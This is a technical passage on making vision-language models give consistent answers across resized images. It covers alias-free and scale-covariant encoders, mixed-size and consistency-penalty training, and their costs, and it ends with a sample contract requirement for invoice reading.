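Anti-aliased resizing reduces aliasing only before the image reaches the model. The encoder then samples the image again, usually in steps of 14 or 16 pixels, and nothing in an ordinary encoder's design makes it treat large and small copies of an image alike.

Engineers can filter the signal before each sampling step inside the network, or build the network from layers that are provably scale-covariant, meaning that their output changes in a corresponding way when the image is rescaled. Both methods work well in image classifiers, but no published vision-language model appears to use a provably scale-covariant encoder. Training an existing model on many image sizes is much easier, but the evidence that it improves consistency is weak.

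### Blurring before each sampling step

Convolutional networks, the main type of vision network before transformers, repeatedly shrink their internal feature maps, often by keeping every second value. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) reviews research that identifies aliasing in these steps as the source of the networks' sensitivity to small image shifts. To reduce this aliasing, Zhang (2019) proposed blurring each feature map before subsampling it.

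Suppose a row of values repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, and a layer keeps the larger value of each successive pair. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the picture moves by one pixel, every pair contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the pattern is lost. With Zhang's method, the layer takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and only then keeps every second value. The original row now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. These results still differ, but by much less, and they have the same average.

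One of the first encoders for combined image and text models used this blur. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The paper evaluated both a convolutional encoder with Zhang's blur and a Vision Transformer, the type that most vision-language models now use.

### Why filtering the samples is not enough

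Between its linear steps, a network applies a nonlinear function to each value, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This puts sharp corners into a smooth wave, adding frequencies that the original wave did not contain. Any new frequencies above the grid's Nyquist limit alias, even though the layer did no subsampling.

A wave that repeats every four pixels shows the effect. Sampled at its peak, it has the values 1, 0, −1, 0. ReLU turns these into 1, 0, 0, 0, so the feature map has an average of 0.25. If the wave moves by half a pixel, the samples are 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, and the average after ReLU rises 41%, to 0.35.

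The remedy is to compute extra values between the samples, apply the nonlinear function on this finer grid, filter out the high frequencies and return to the original grid. With twice as many samples, the average in the example varies only between 0.30 and 0.33. Some aliasing remains because ReLU creates infinitely many frequencies. A polynomial multiplies the highest frequency by at most its degree, so a fine enough grid can represent every frequency it creates. Michaeli and colleagues used polynomials in a convolutional network in 2023 to guarantee exact stability under fractional shifts. Michaeli and Soudry found that polynomials significantly reduced the accuracy of their transformer, so they kept GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and accepted a small loss of consistency.

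### A patch is a coarse sample

A Vision Transformer subsamples an image once, when it turns patches into tokens, and then keeps the same number of tokens. With 16-pixel patches, this step is equivalent to sliding a set of filters across the image and keeping their outputs only at every sixteenth position in each direction.

A grid with one sample every 16 pixels can represent only waves that repeat every 32 pixels or more. Each token can still keep finer detail in its channels. A 16 × 16 colour patch contains 768 numbers, so a token with 768 channels has room for all of them. But when the picture moves by a few pixels, the numbers in every token change, and no shift of the token grid reproduces the change.

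Zhang's remedy would remove far too much detail here. The filters that produce the tokens are linear, so blurring their outputs has the same effect as blurring the image first. To prevent aliasing, the blur would have to remove everything that a sixteenfold reduction removes. A 224 × 224 image would then give the model no more detail than a 14 × 14 copy.

Michaeli and Soudry instead reach the token grid through several smaller sampling steps, with a filter before each one and nonlinear functions in between. This lets the network record fine detail in coarser form before a filter removes it. For example, one channel could turn fine stripes into a smooth map of where stripes occur.

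Attention needs changes too. Vision Transformers commonly add a code for its absolute position to each token, which ties the result to the grid. Standard attention also compares tokens with one another through a nonlinear function, softmax, which breaks the matching under fractional shifts. The alias-free model uses no position codes and compares channels instead of tokens. It derives two sets of channels from the tokens, called keys (*K*) and queries (*Q*), and scales every channel to the same overall magnitude. To compare key channel *i* with query channel *j*, it computes

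Σ *K*ᵢ(*n*) *Q*ⱼ(*n*)

over all token positions *n*. A shift moves both channels together and leaves the sum unchanged, so the model can apply any function to these sums safely. An earlier proposal, by Qian and colleagues in 2021, added a low-pass filter after standard attention. Michaeli and Soudry describe it as only a partial solution because the attention step itself still breaks the matching.

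The table shows their results for a transformer with 26 million parameters on ImageNet. "Adaptive sampling" is a rival method that chooses sampling positions based on the image's content. In the worst-case column, an image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly after every shift of up to three pixels, in half-pixel steps.

| Model | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy |
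|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

These shifts are cyclic, so whatever leaves one side of the picture re-enters on the other. The alias-free model also outperformed the alternatives when the researchers moved the crop, as a moving camera would, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

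It doesn't cover resizing either. Enlarging a picture by 10% around its left edge hardly moves an object near that edge, but it moves one 500 pixels away by 50 pixels. No single shift describes both changes, and every object also grows relative to the network's filters. Alias-free layers could still help when a small resize moves edges across patch boundaries, which can make a model miscount, but they don't make the network respond the same way to a large dog and a small one.

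### A layer that scales with the picture

A scale-covariant network gets this property from its filters. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, build one from Gaussian blurs and their derivatives, which respond to edges, lines and blobs. The proof for one layer starts from the scale covariance of Gaussian blur. With the standard deviation *σ* in place of the variance, if *f*′ is a copy of picture *f* enlarged by a factor *s*, then

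*L*′(*sx*; *sσ*) = *L*(*x*; *σ*)

Let ∂₁ be the derivative in the horizontal direction. Differentiating both sides with respect to the original horizontal position brings out a factor of *s* on the left:

*s* · ∂₁*L*′(*sx*; *sσ*) = ∂₁*L*(*x*; *σ*)

An enlarged picture has gentler slopes, so its derivatives are smaller. Multiplying both sides by *σ* corrects for this:

(*sσ*) · ∂₁*L*′(*sx*; *sσ*) = *σ* · ∂₁*L*(*x*; *σ*)

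Each side is now a derivative multiplied by the width of its own blur, and the two are equal. For example, if brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel and the blur width is 2, the product is 20. In a copy twice the size, brightness rises by 5 levels per pixel and the matching blur width is 4, so the product is again 20. Second derivatives work the same way, with *σ*² in place of *σ*.

A Gaussian-derivative layer adds up these corrected derivatives with learned weights *a* to *e* and then applies ReLU:

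*F*(*x*; *σ*) = ReLU(*aσ*∂₁*L* + *bσ*∂₂*L* + *cσ*²∂₁₁*L* + *dσ*²∂₁₂*L* + *eσ*²∂₂₂*L*)

Every term has the same value at matching points in the two pictures. ReLU acts on each point separately, so it preserves the match:

*F*′(*sx*; *sσ*) = *F*(*x*; *σ*)

The layer's output is also a picture, and enlarging the input produces an enlarged copy of that output. The same argument therefore applies to any number of layers, as long as every blur width is multiplied by *s*. The network has 18 layers, and its blur widths grow by a constant ratio from one level to the next, so multiplying the first width by *s* multiplies them all by *s*. Its skip connections, which add a block's input back to its output, preserve the match because both parts of the sum already satisfy it.

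### From matching features to one answer

Covariance alone doesn't keep the label constant, because the matching response in the enlarged picture appears at a different blur width. The network therefore runs several copies of itself, called scale channels. They share the same learned weights but start from different blur widths *σ*₀. Let *M*(*f*; *σ*₀) be the largest response for one class, such as "dog", anywhere in the final map of a channel. Covariance gives

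*M*(*f*′; *sσ*₀) = *M*(*f*; *σ*₀)

If the network takes the maximum over every positive *σ*₀, both pictures produce the same set of responses and get the same score. Averaging over the channels also gives them the same score if the average gives equal weight to equal ratios of width. The label can't change because this holds for every class.

How well the network handles new sizes depends on how it combines its channels. Jansson and Lindeberg tested an older design that passed all the channels' outputs to a fully connected layer. It did no better than a standard convolutional network on new sizes, because that layer could learn a different rule for each channel. In another design, every channel slid a window of fixed size across its own rescaled copy of the image. Channels with enlarged copies processed many off-centre views of an object, while those with reduced copies processed only the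 central view, so the maximum was taken over different views at different sizes.

One network design gives every channel an input of the same size. Some channels receive a small central region in fine detail, and others receive a larger region at lower resolution. When trained on handwritten digits of one size, the network performed almost identically across an eightfold range of sizes.

### What finite ranges and borders do to the proof

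A real network has only a few channels. The 2026 network has six, and their starting widths increase by a factor of √2 from one channel to the next. The invariance proof therefore holds exactly only when the size changes by a power of √2, and even then responses can move outside the range the channels cover. The table shows the effect of doubling or halving a picture's size. Each letter stands for one channel's response to the original picture.

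| Starting blur width (pixels) | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| Twice the size | new | new | A | B | C | D |
| Half the size | C | D | E | F | new | new |

If the largest response to the original is C or D, it stays in range after both changes. If it is E or F, doubling the picture pushes it out of range. The score can also change when the original maximum stays in range, if a new response is larger. Extra channels at the ends of the range make both failures less likely.

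The proof also assumes that an image is continuous and infinite. Near the edge of a real image, the filters extend past the available pixels, so the software has to fill in the missing ones, for example by mirroring the image. The wider the blur, the further this filled-in content affects the result. Using only the response at the central pixel limits the problem, but this works only if the object is centred.

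On a pixel grid, narrow filters are not exact scaled-down copies of wide ones. The network uses the discrete Gaussian kernel described earlier. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) tested several options in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, and this kernel performed best or among the best.

### Trained at one size, tested at others

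Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained the 2026 network on images of one size and tested it on copies between half and twice that size. Four of the nine test sizes fell midway between powers of √2, where the proof gives no exact guarantee. An ordinary network usually does badly on such a test because it was not trained on objects at the other sizes.

The network labelled 94.3% of small clothing pictures correctly at the training size, and its accuracy stayed nearly constant across sizes, dropping slightly for the smallest copies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached about 92%. This was about 7 percentage points better than their 2024 network, which had fewer layers and no skip connections, and accuracy also varied less with image size.

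STL-10 is a harder dataset of larger photographs, 96 × 96 pixels, showing ten kinds of animals and vehicles that are not always in the centre. The researchers removed about a tenth of the images, mostly because of poor quality or artificial borders. After training on the remaining training images, the network labelled 88.2% to 89.5% correctly at the original size, depending on how it combined the channels. At twice the size, accuracy did not fall when the network used the maximum or a smooth approximation to it, and fell only slightly when it used the average. At half the size, accuracy was up to 9 to 11.5 points lower.

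As the theory predicts, the channels that contributed most to the answer also shifted to proportionally wider blurs as the pictures grew, although the trend was less sharp on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10.

The loss at half size has several possible causes. The smaller copies contain less detail, and narrow filters are less accurate on a grid. The smallest copies also contain the most mirrored content, because the researchers extended every test image to 192 × 192 pixels by mirroring it at the borders. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

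The test also covers only half of what monotone refinement requires. A ten-class classifier has to name a class even when the picture is too small to recognise. To satisfy monotone refinement, it would need a reliable way to answer "cannot tell".

### Why vision-language models don't use these networks

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The STL-10 network has 2.07 million parameters and was trained on about 8,000 labelled images. The CLIP encoders in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) have 22 million to 1.84 billion parameters. Covariant networks might also work at that size, but nobody appears to have shown that they do.

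Computation grows quickly as well. The Gaussian-derivative network never subsamples, so for a 1024 × 1024 image each layer has about a million positions in every channel, compared with 4,096 in a Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches. Subsampling the heavily blurred maps, which need fewer samples, would avoid some of this computation, but every subsampling step would need the filtering described above. Even the alias-free transformer, which uses a token grid, took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

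A harder problem is that a covariant encoder doesn't make the whole model consistent. Let *E* be the encoder and *D* the language model, so that the answer is *D*(*E*(*x*)). If the encoder is covariant, resizing the image changes its features by a known transformation *T*:

*E*(*R*(*x*)) = *T*(*E*(*x*))

The answers to the two copies are then certain to agree only if the language model ignores this transformation:

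*D*(*T*(*z*)) = *D*(*z*)

An ordinary language model has no such property. When the features move to other positions or scale channels, the number or order of the visual tokens changes, and the model may use them differently. Pooling the strongest responses over positions and scales would solve this by giving the language model the same features for both copies, but it would also discard the location information that a model needs for tasks such as reading a receipt.

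The software around the encoder would also need to change, because the tiling switches that Lin and colleagues studied happen before the encoder runs. The proof covers resizing one whole picture, not switching from two tiles to four.

Adding a canonicaliser to an existing encoder may be easier than redesigning the encoder completely. A canonicaliser brings its input to a standard form before the rest of the network processes it. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) applies one to four kinds of Vision Transformer and reports better accuracy and consistency on ImageNet when objects change size locally. It also notes that transformers designed to handle several scales generally lack a strict guarantee. The paper's results are for vision tasks without a language model.

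### Training on many sizes

Some inconsistency comes from training. The original CLIP encoder was trained on images of one fixed size. *QLIP* (2025) argues that this biases the encoder towards features of a particular size, and reports that changing an image by only a few pixels can substantially reduce its ability to recognise the content. *QLIP* changes how the image is divided into tokens without changing the encoder's weights. Training on many sizes instead requires no new architecture, but does not guarantee consistency.

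Li and colleagues tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to be consistent across scales. They took 628 images with questions about spatial reasoning, resized each to the twelve sizes used in Res-Bench, and trained the model on the resulting 7,536 examples for ten rounds. None of the images were in the test set.

The table shows the effect on each category of Res-Bench. Li and colleagues report RCE, which is ACE divided by average accuracy, so the ACE figures here are RCE multiplied by average accuracy.

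| Category | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RCE before | RCE after | ACE before | ACE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 67.8% | 67.0% | 0.369 | 0.433 | 0.250 | 0.290 |
| Fine-grained perception | 51.0% | 49.5% | 0.578 | 0.546 | 0.295 | 0.270 |
| Reasoning about objects | 45.4% | 60.7% | 0.539 | 0.478 | 0.245 | 0.290 |
| Logic | 46.9% | 44.5% | 0.309 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.125 |
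| Mathematics | 26.6% | 29.5% | 0.658 | 0.576 | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| Reading text | 54.0% | 54.0% | 1.230 | 1.281 | 0.664 | 0.692 |

Measured by RCE, performance became less stable on coarse perception and reading but more stable on the other four categories. Overall RCE fell from 0.461 to 0.433, and Li and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to be robust to resolution.

The evidence for that is weak. Accuracy rose by 15 points on reasoning about objects, the category closest to the training questions. RCE in that category fell only because the average accuracy in its denominator rose, while the ups and downs grew from 0.245 to 0.290. Across all categories, ACE barely changed, from 0.224 to 0.220, and the gain in accuracy explains about 70% of the fall in RCE.

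Many of these changes could also be due to chance. Each category has 200 questions, so if one answer in twenty switched at random between neighbouring sizes, two tests of the same model would typically differ in ACE by about 0.04. No category changed by much more than that, so the apparent losses of stability are as uncertain as the gains.

ACE also counts improvement with image size as instability, which matters most for reading tasks. When the fine-tuned model extracted key information from documents, its accuracy rose from 0% on the smallest copies to 82% on the largest, which accounts for nearly all of its ACE of 0.825 on this task.

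The comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, not with one trained on the same images at a single size, so the extra accuracy may come from training on spatial questions rather than from the mixture of sizes. A better test would be to train two models on the same questions for the same number of steps, one with images of mixed sizes and the other with images of a single size.

Mixed-size training can also teach a model to answer when the image is too small to read. If every copy of a receipt keeps the label "£48.60", the model learns to state a total even when the digits are 2 pixels tall. To teach monotone refinement, the label would have to change to "cannot tell" in copies below the minimum size needed to answer the question.

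*CARES* (2025) suggests a way to estimate that size automatically. It runs a vision-language model on each example at several resolutions, records which one is sufficient, and trains a small selector to predict it. For more than 95% of 1,000 examples, the recorded resolution was the same whether the model had 2 billion parameters or 235 billion. This suggests that the minimum size depends largely on the image and the question, although current models may still need a higher resolution than a person would.

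The selector is meant to choose a suitable resolution, not to make answers agree. *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models* (2025) likewise picks one of five input sizes for each type of task, then trains the model further at that size. Neither method directly penalises a model for giving different answers to two differently sized copies of an image.

### Training against disagreement

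A more direct approach would add such a penalty to the training loss. Let *p*(*a* | *x*, *q*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q* about image *x*. Training would then minimise

error on *x* + error on *R*(*x*) + *λ* · *d*(*p*(· | *x*, *q*), *p*(· | *R*(*x*), *q*))

where *d* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and *λ* sets how much the disagreement counts. The last term needs no correct answers, so engineers could also apply it to unlabelled images.

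No published work appears to train a vision-language model with a penalty on disagreement between image sizes, but related methods exist. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) penalizes disagreement under other changes to the input. Its tests add unrelated facts or misleading descriptions to questions about images, and irrelevant pictures to questions about text. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) trains models to give stable answers when an image changes in ways that should not affect the answer. Its method, ConsistRoll, needs no new architecture or extra human labels, but according to the paper, it can fail if the change alters the meaning of the image.

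Heavy shrinking is a change of that kind, so a symmetric penalty would be a poor choice for it. If the large receipt is readable and the small one isn't, such a penalty pushes the model either to guess on the small copy or to become less certain about the large one. For questions with a single short answer, a one-sided penalty would fit monotone refinement better:

Σ *p*(*a* | *R*(*x*), *q*) · [1 − *p*(*a* | *x*, *q*)], over all *a* except "cannot tell"

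If the model samples each answer from its probabilities, the penalty is the chance that it makes a claim about the small copy that differs from its answer for the large one. Suppose it always answers "£48.60" for the large receipt. If it answers "cannot tell" for the smallest copy 60% of the time and "£71.20" otherwise, the penalty is 0.4. If it always abstains on that copy, the penalty is zero. A model that abstains on everything would also have a penalty of zero, so the loss must keep its error terms and count "cannot tell" as correct only below the minimum size.

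The choice of training pairs would matter too. Two images that differ by one pixel but fall on opposite sides of a tiling threshold show almost the same picture, so a symmetric penalty is reasonable for them. Lin and colleagues built such pairs to measure answer flips, and the same procedure could supply training data. They did not test a training method, so it is unknown whether a model trained on some thresholds would become stable at others.

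## What does enforcing consistency cost?

Enforcing consistency can reduce detail and require more computation and time. It can also make a model ignore differences that matter, and a service that rejects inconsistent images will turn away some harmless ones. No published study appears to measure all of these effects on one model, so the estimates in this section come from separate experiments and simple arithmetic.

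### Small print

Smoothing removes small print first. The digit 8 has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them. If these five bands are equally tall, the strokes of a digit *h* pixels tall repeat every 0.4*h* pixels. After a Gaussian blur of standard deviation *σ*, the share of their contrast that remains is about

exp(−123 *σ*² / *h*²)

| Digit height | Blur of 0.5 pixels | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |
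|---|---|---|---|
| 32 px | 97% | 89% | 62% |
| 16 px | 89% | 62% | 15% |
| 8 px | 62% | 15% | 0.04% |
| 5 px | 29% | 0.7% | 0% |

A one-pixel blur, the width that could help with edges between patches, reduces the contrast of black digits 5 pixels tall on white paper to less than two brightness levels out of 255. Vohra and Xu found that current models can read about half of codes with capitals of roughly that size, so a blur at the model's own resolution would probably make the smallest readable text unreadable. Anti-aliasing before shrinking an image does much less harm, because it mostly removes detail that the smaller image could not hold anyway. In Lohn's tests, it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 points.

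Shrinking every image to a size that is just sufficient for the question would also make answers agree more often. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution as a First-Class Decision*, trained a small network to choose that size using the question and a 384-pixel copy of the image. For the training data, they ran Qwen3-VL-8B on ten sizes of each image and picked the smallest size that produced an answer with the same meaning as the full-size answer. This directly estimates the minimum size for a question, but when the full-size answer is wrong, it finds the smallest size that gives the same wrong answer.

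With the chosen sizes, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on twelve benchmarks fell only from 73.4 to 72.8, but some individual scores fell more. The model lost 1.8 points on infographics, 1.9 on detailed real-world images and 3.4 on expert-level questions. Its scores on two tests of reading text and documents barely changed.

### One configuration for both images

Small resizes can flip answers by switching a model's visual configuration, and Lin and colleagues measured the effect of preventing the switch. They processed both images in each one-pixel pair with the same configuration, either the smaller or the larger of the two. The table shows the changes from normal processing.

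| Model | Shared configuration | Disagreement (points) | Accuracy (points) | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | smaller | −3.3 | −0.3 | −3.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | larger | −4.1 | 0.0 | +3.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | smaller | −4.8 | −2.7 | −37.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | larger | −7.0 | +3.0 | +37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | smaller | −6.5 | −2.4 | −24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | larger | −6.7 | +2.0 | +24.0% |
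| InternVL3-8B | smaller | −9.0 | −0.4 | −44.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | larger | −7.4 | +0.7 | +44.2% |

Disagreement fell in all eight cases. For each model, the two changes in accuracy average to within 0.2 points of zero. The design should produce this result, because normal processing already gives one image of each pair the smaller configuration and the other the larger. Sharing a configuration therefore has almost no effect on accuracy by itself. The gain or loss comes from using more or fewer tokens.

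Enforcing consistency adds few tokens here only because the two images are almost the same size. Suppose a model uses one token for every 28 × 28 pixels. A 448-pixel square then needs 256 tokens and a 1344-pixel square needs 2,304. Giving both the larger grid would use nine times as many tokens for the small image, while giving both the smaller grid would discard eight ninths of the large image's pixels.

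A developer might offset the extra computation by discarding visual tokens inside the model, but this can also change the model's answers. *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?* (2025) found that five methods of this kind changed 8% to 15% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on two standard question sets. These figures count any changed answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the flips in the table, but discarding tokens could easily introduce as much instability as the shared configuration removes.

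### Reading an image at several sizes

Another option is to show the model several copies of an image and compare or combine what it finds. For a 1344-pixel square with copies at 896 and 448 pixels, the token count is

48² + 32² + 16² = 2,304 + 1,024 + 256 = 3,584

This takes 1.56 times as much compute as the large image alone. Repeated halving takes less, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 4/3.

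The delay depends more on how many answers the model writes. Xia and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B took an average of 1.04 seconds to process the image and question before starting its answer. Suppose the large image takes one second and processing time is proportional to the number of tokens.

| Method | Answer takes 2 seconds to write | Answer takes 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, one answer | 3.0 s | 1.1 s |
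| Three copies together, one answer | 3.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Three copies, three answers in turn | 7.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Three copies, three answers at once | 3.0 s | 1.1 s |

Running the model on all three copies in parallel saves time but not computation. Putting the copies in one prompt may take longer than the table suggests, because the work of comparing tokens with one another grows with the square of their number and would rise by a factor of 2.4.

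ScaleGuard, the defence that compares the text found at different sizes, needs ten views of each image. Nine of them are small, so the ten views contain only about twice as many pixels as the 512-pixel view alone. But the model has to transcribe every view, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long this takes.

A smaller model could do some of the checking. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the stability of small open models' answers under image changes predicts, with high precision, whether much larger commercial models answer correctly. These changes included small shifts and padded rescaling, so the result may carry over to other resizes.

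Quiring and colleagues note that resizing images by area resampling is slower than using the vulnerable methods, which may matter in real-time systems. The difference is probably small compared with a second of model processing.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also become consistent by ignoring real differences. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe this failure as excessive invariance. Let *D*(*x*) be a classifier's label for image *x* and *o*(*x*) the label a person would give. An ordinary adversarial example changes *D* but not *o*. Excessive invariance is the reverse:

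*o*(*x*) ≠ *o*(*x*′), but *D*(*x*) = *D*(*x*′)

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It outputs the class scores and all the other values needed to reconstruct the image. They combined the scores from one image with the other values from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A different attack produced the same failure in an ordinary network. Nobody had trained these networks to be consistent. Jacobsen and colleagues mainly blame the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the label.

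Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a robustness requirement can make the problem worse. Suppose a model must keep its answer under every change up to a certain size. If a change within that limit can alter an image's true label, the model must give the same answer to two images with different true labels. A smaller limit avoids this, but it leaves the model free to fail on larger changes that don't affect the label. Simple measures of distance can't separate changes that alter the label from changes that don't. A measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would already solve the classification task.

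Tramèr and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was mathematically proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. They edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and for 88% of them most people agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

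Enforcing consistency across image sizes is most likely to make a model miss real differences when the specification sets the minimum size too low. Receipts for £48.60 and £46.60 can look almost identical once their digits are 2 pixels tall, so a model that must match its full-size answer on both small copies will struggle to tell them apart. The risk is much smaller if the minimum keeps digits readable. Changing each pixel of a 28 × 28 digit independently gives 784 adjustable values, enough to draw a different digit. Resizing with a fixed kernel has only two, the new width and height, and can't turn a readable 6 into an 8.

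Training could still make a model invariant to more changes than intended. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained to withstand changes of up to 20% of the brightness range was also worse than an undefended model at noticing meaningful changes of 30% or more. Penalizing disagreement between a model's outputs at different image sizes might similarly teach it to neglect fine detail at full size, though nobody appears to have tested this. Networks with built-in scale invariance may also be unable to distinguish two coins with the same design but different diameters.

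Later work has partly confirmed the trade-off. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier to resist small misleading changes. Its accuracy on digits that people had edited into other digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once gave a better balance:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Misleading changes | Meaningful changes |
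|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Misleading changes only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

This worked only with human labels. The algorithm that generated the training examples often mislabeled them, an error Rauter and colleagues trace to the earlier work.

Excessive invariance also occurs in classifiers of natural images. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually altered a photograph of a goose until it looked like a Scottish terrier, while an ImageNet classifier kept labeling it a goose with high confidence. They found similar sequences of images for convolutional networks and transformers, with and without robustness training.

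Built-in invariance can also make a classifier easier to attack. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, consider two grey images, one with a white dot and one with a black dot. A linear classifier that ignores the dot's position can tell them apart only by their average brightness. In a 28 × 28 image, darkening every pixel by less than a fifth of a brightness level cancels the white dot's effect on that average. The paper reports that shift invariance also reduces robustness on real datasets, but its results concern shifts, not changes of scale.

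### False alarms

If a service rejects images that produce inconsistent answers, rare attacks make even a low false-alarm rate expensive. Let *p* be the share of images that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the check rejects, and *f* the share of clean images that it rejects. The share of rejected images that are real attacks is

*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

ScaleGuard rejected 40% of attack images when the attacker didn't know about it. At that rate, if a service received a million images a day and one in 10,000 were an attack, the check would stop 40 of the 100 daily attacks. The table shows how many clean images it would also reject, and how the result would change if one image in 100 were an attack.

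| False-alarm rate | Clean images rejected per day | Rejections that are attacks, 1 in 10,000 | Rejections that are attacks, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 26,997 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.4% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.8% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29% | 98% |

ScaleGuard rejected none of 110 clean images, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 2.7%. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean that only about one in every hundred rejections was a real attack. That calculation already assumes the check catches every attack, so better detection would help little.

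If one in 10,000 images is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.004% for half of the rejections to be real attacks. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 clean images without a false alarm. A service can reduce the harm from false alarms by asking the user to confirm the next action instead of refusing the image, or by checking only images that could trigger a sensitive action.

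### Do consistency and accuracy trade off?

The Res-Bench results don't show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though eight models are too few to rule one out. Li and colleagues, however, conclude from them that there is a "clear and critical trade-off between peak performance and robustness". Across the eight models, the rank correlation between a model's highest accuracy and its ACE, their measure of instability, is 0.83. But ACE includes the normal benefit of a larger image, and without that part the correlation falls to zero.

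Schild and de Melo's enlargement tests are better evidence for a trade-off, because stability fell as accuracy rose in the Qwen3-VL family, though not in the older Qwen2.5-VL family.

Training for consistency does not have to make a model worse. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) rewarded a model for giving consistent answers to logically equivalent questions about one image and reported substantial performance gains.

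Whether agreement helps probably depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about three versions of an image, its errors are independent, and the majority answer becomes the final answer. If each answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, the majority is right 74% of the time. If each has only a one-fifth chance, the majority is right 10% of the time.

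Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, tested a related method. For each question, they briefly adjusted the model's weights to make its answers to several versions of the question agree, partly by pulling them towards the most common answer. With reworded questions, Qwen2-VL's consistency rose from 66% to 94% and its accuracy from 67% to 72%. With images redrawn in different artistic styles, consistency rose from 62% to 99%, but accuracy rose only from 21% to 23%.

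## How would the requirement be written and tested?

A company that buys software to read invoice totals can require scale consistency in the contract. The company has to choose the numbers itself, because neither the main European law on AI nor the international standards on neural-network robustness set any for resampling.

### What existing rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and be protected against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article also requires consistent performance over a system's lifetime, but not across resized copies of one image. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't mention image size or resampling. Most invoice-reading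 systems would probably not count as high-risk.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural network robustness. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness properties. Their published scopes describe types of methods and don't mention resampling, so a developer could follow both parts without ever testing a resized image.

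### A sample requirement

1. Questions: the requirement covers the question "What is the total amount due?" for printed invoices that show one such total. An answer consists of an amount and a currency.
2. Sizes: the digits of the total are 10 to 30 pixels tall in the image that the model receives, after every resize.
3. Kernels: testers make smaller copies with area, bilinear and bicubic kernels, stretched to match the shrink factor. The system's own software uses area resampling.
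4. Relation: every copy within these sizes must produce the same amount and currency as the largest copy.
5. Accuracy floor: at every tested size, the system must give the correct total for at least 98% of invoices. "Cannot tell" counts as wrong.
6. Abstention: if the digits are less than 10 pixels tall, the system may answer "cannot tell". Any total it does give must match its answer for the largest copy.
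7. Flip rate: for each tested size and kernel, at most 1% of invoices may break clause 4 or 6. At most 3% may break clause 4 anywhere in the tested range.
8. Adversarial images: the system must show the person approving a payment the exact image that the model received. In tests by attackers who know the defences, at most 1% of attack images may lead to an unconfirmed payment of the hidden amount.

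### Reasons for the clauses

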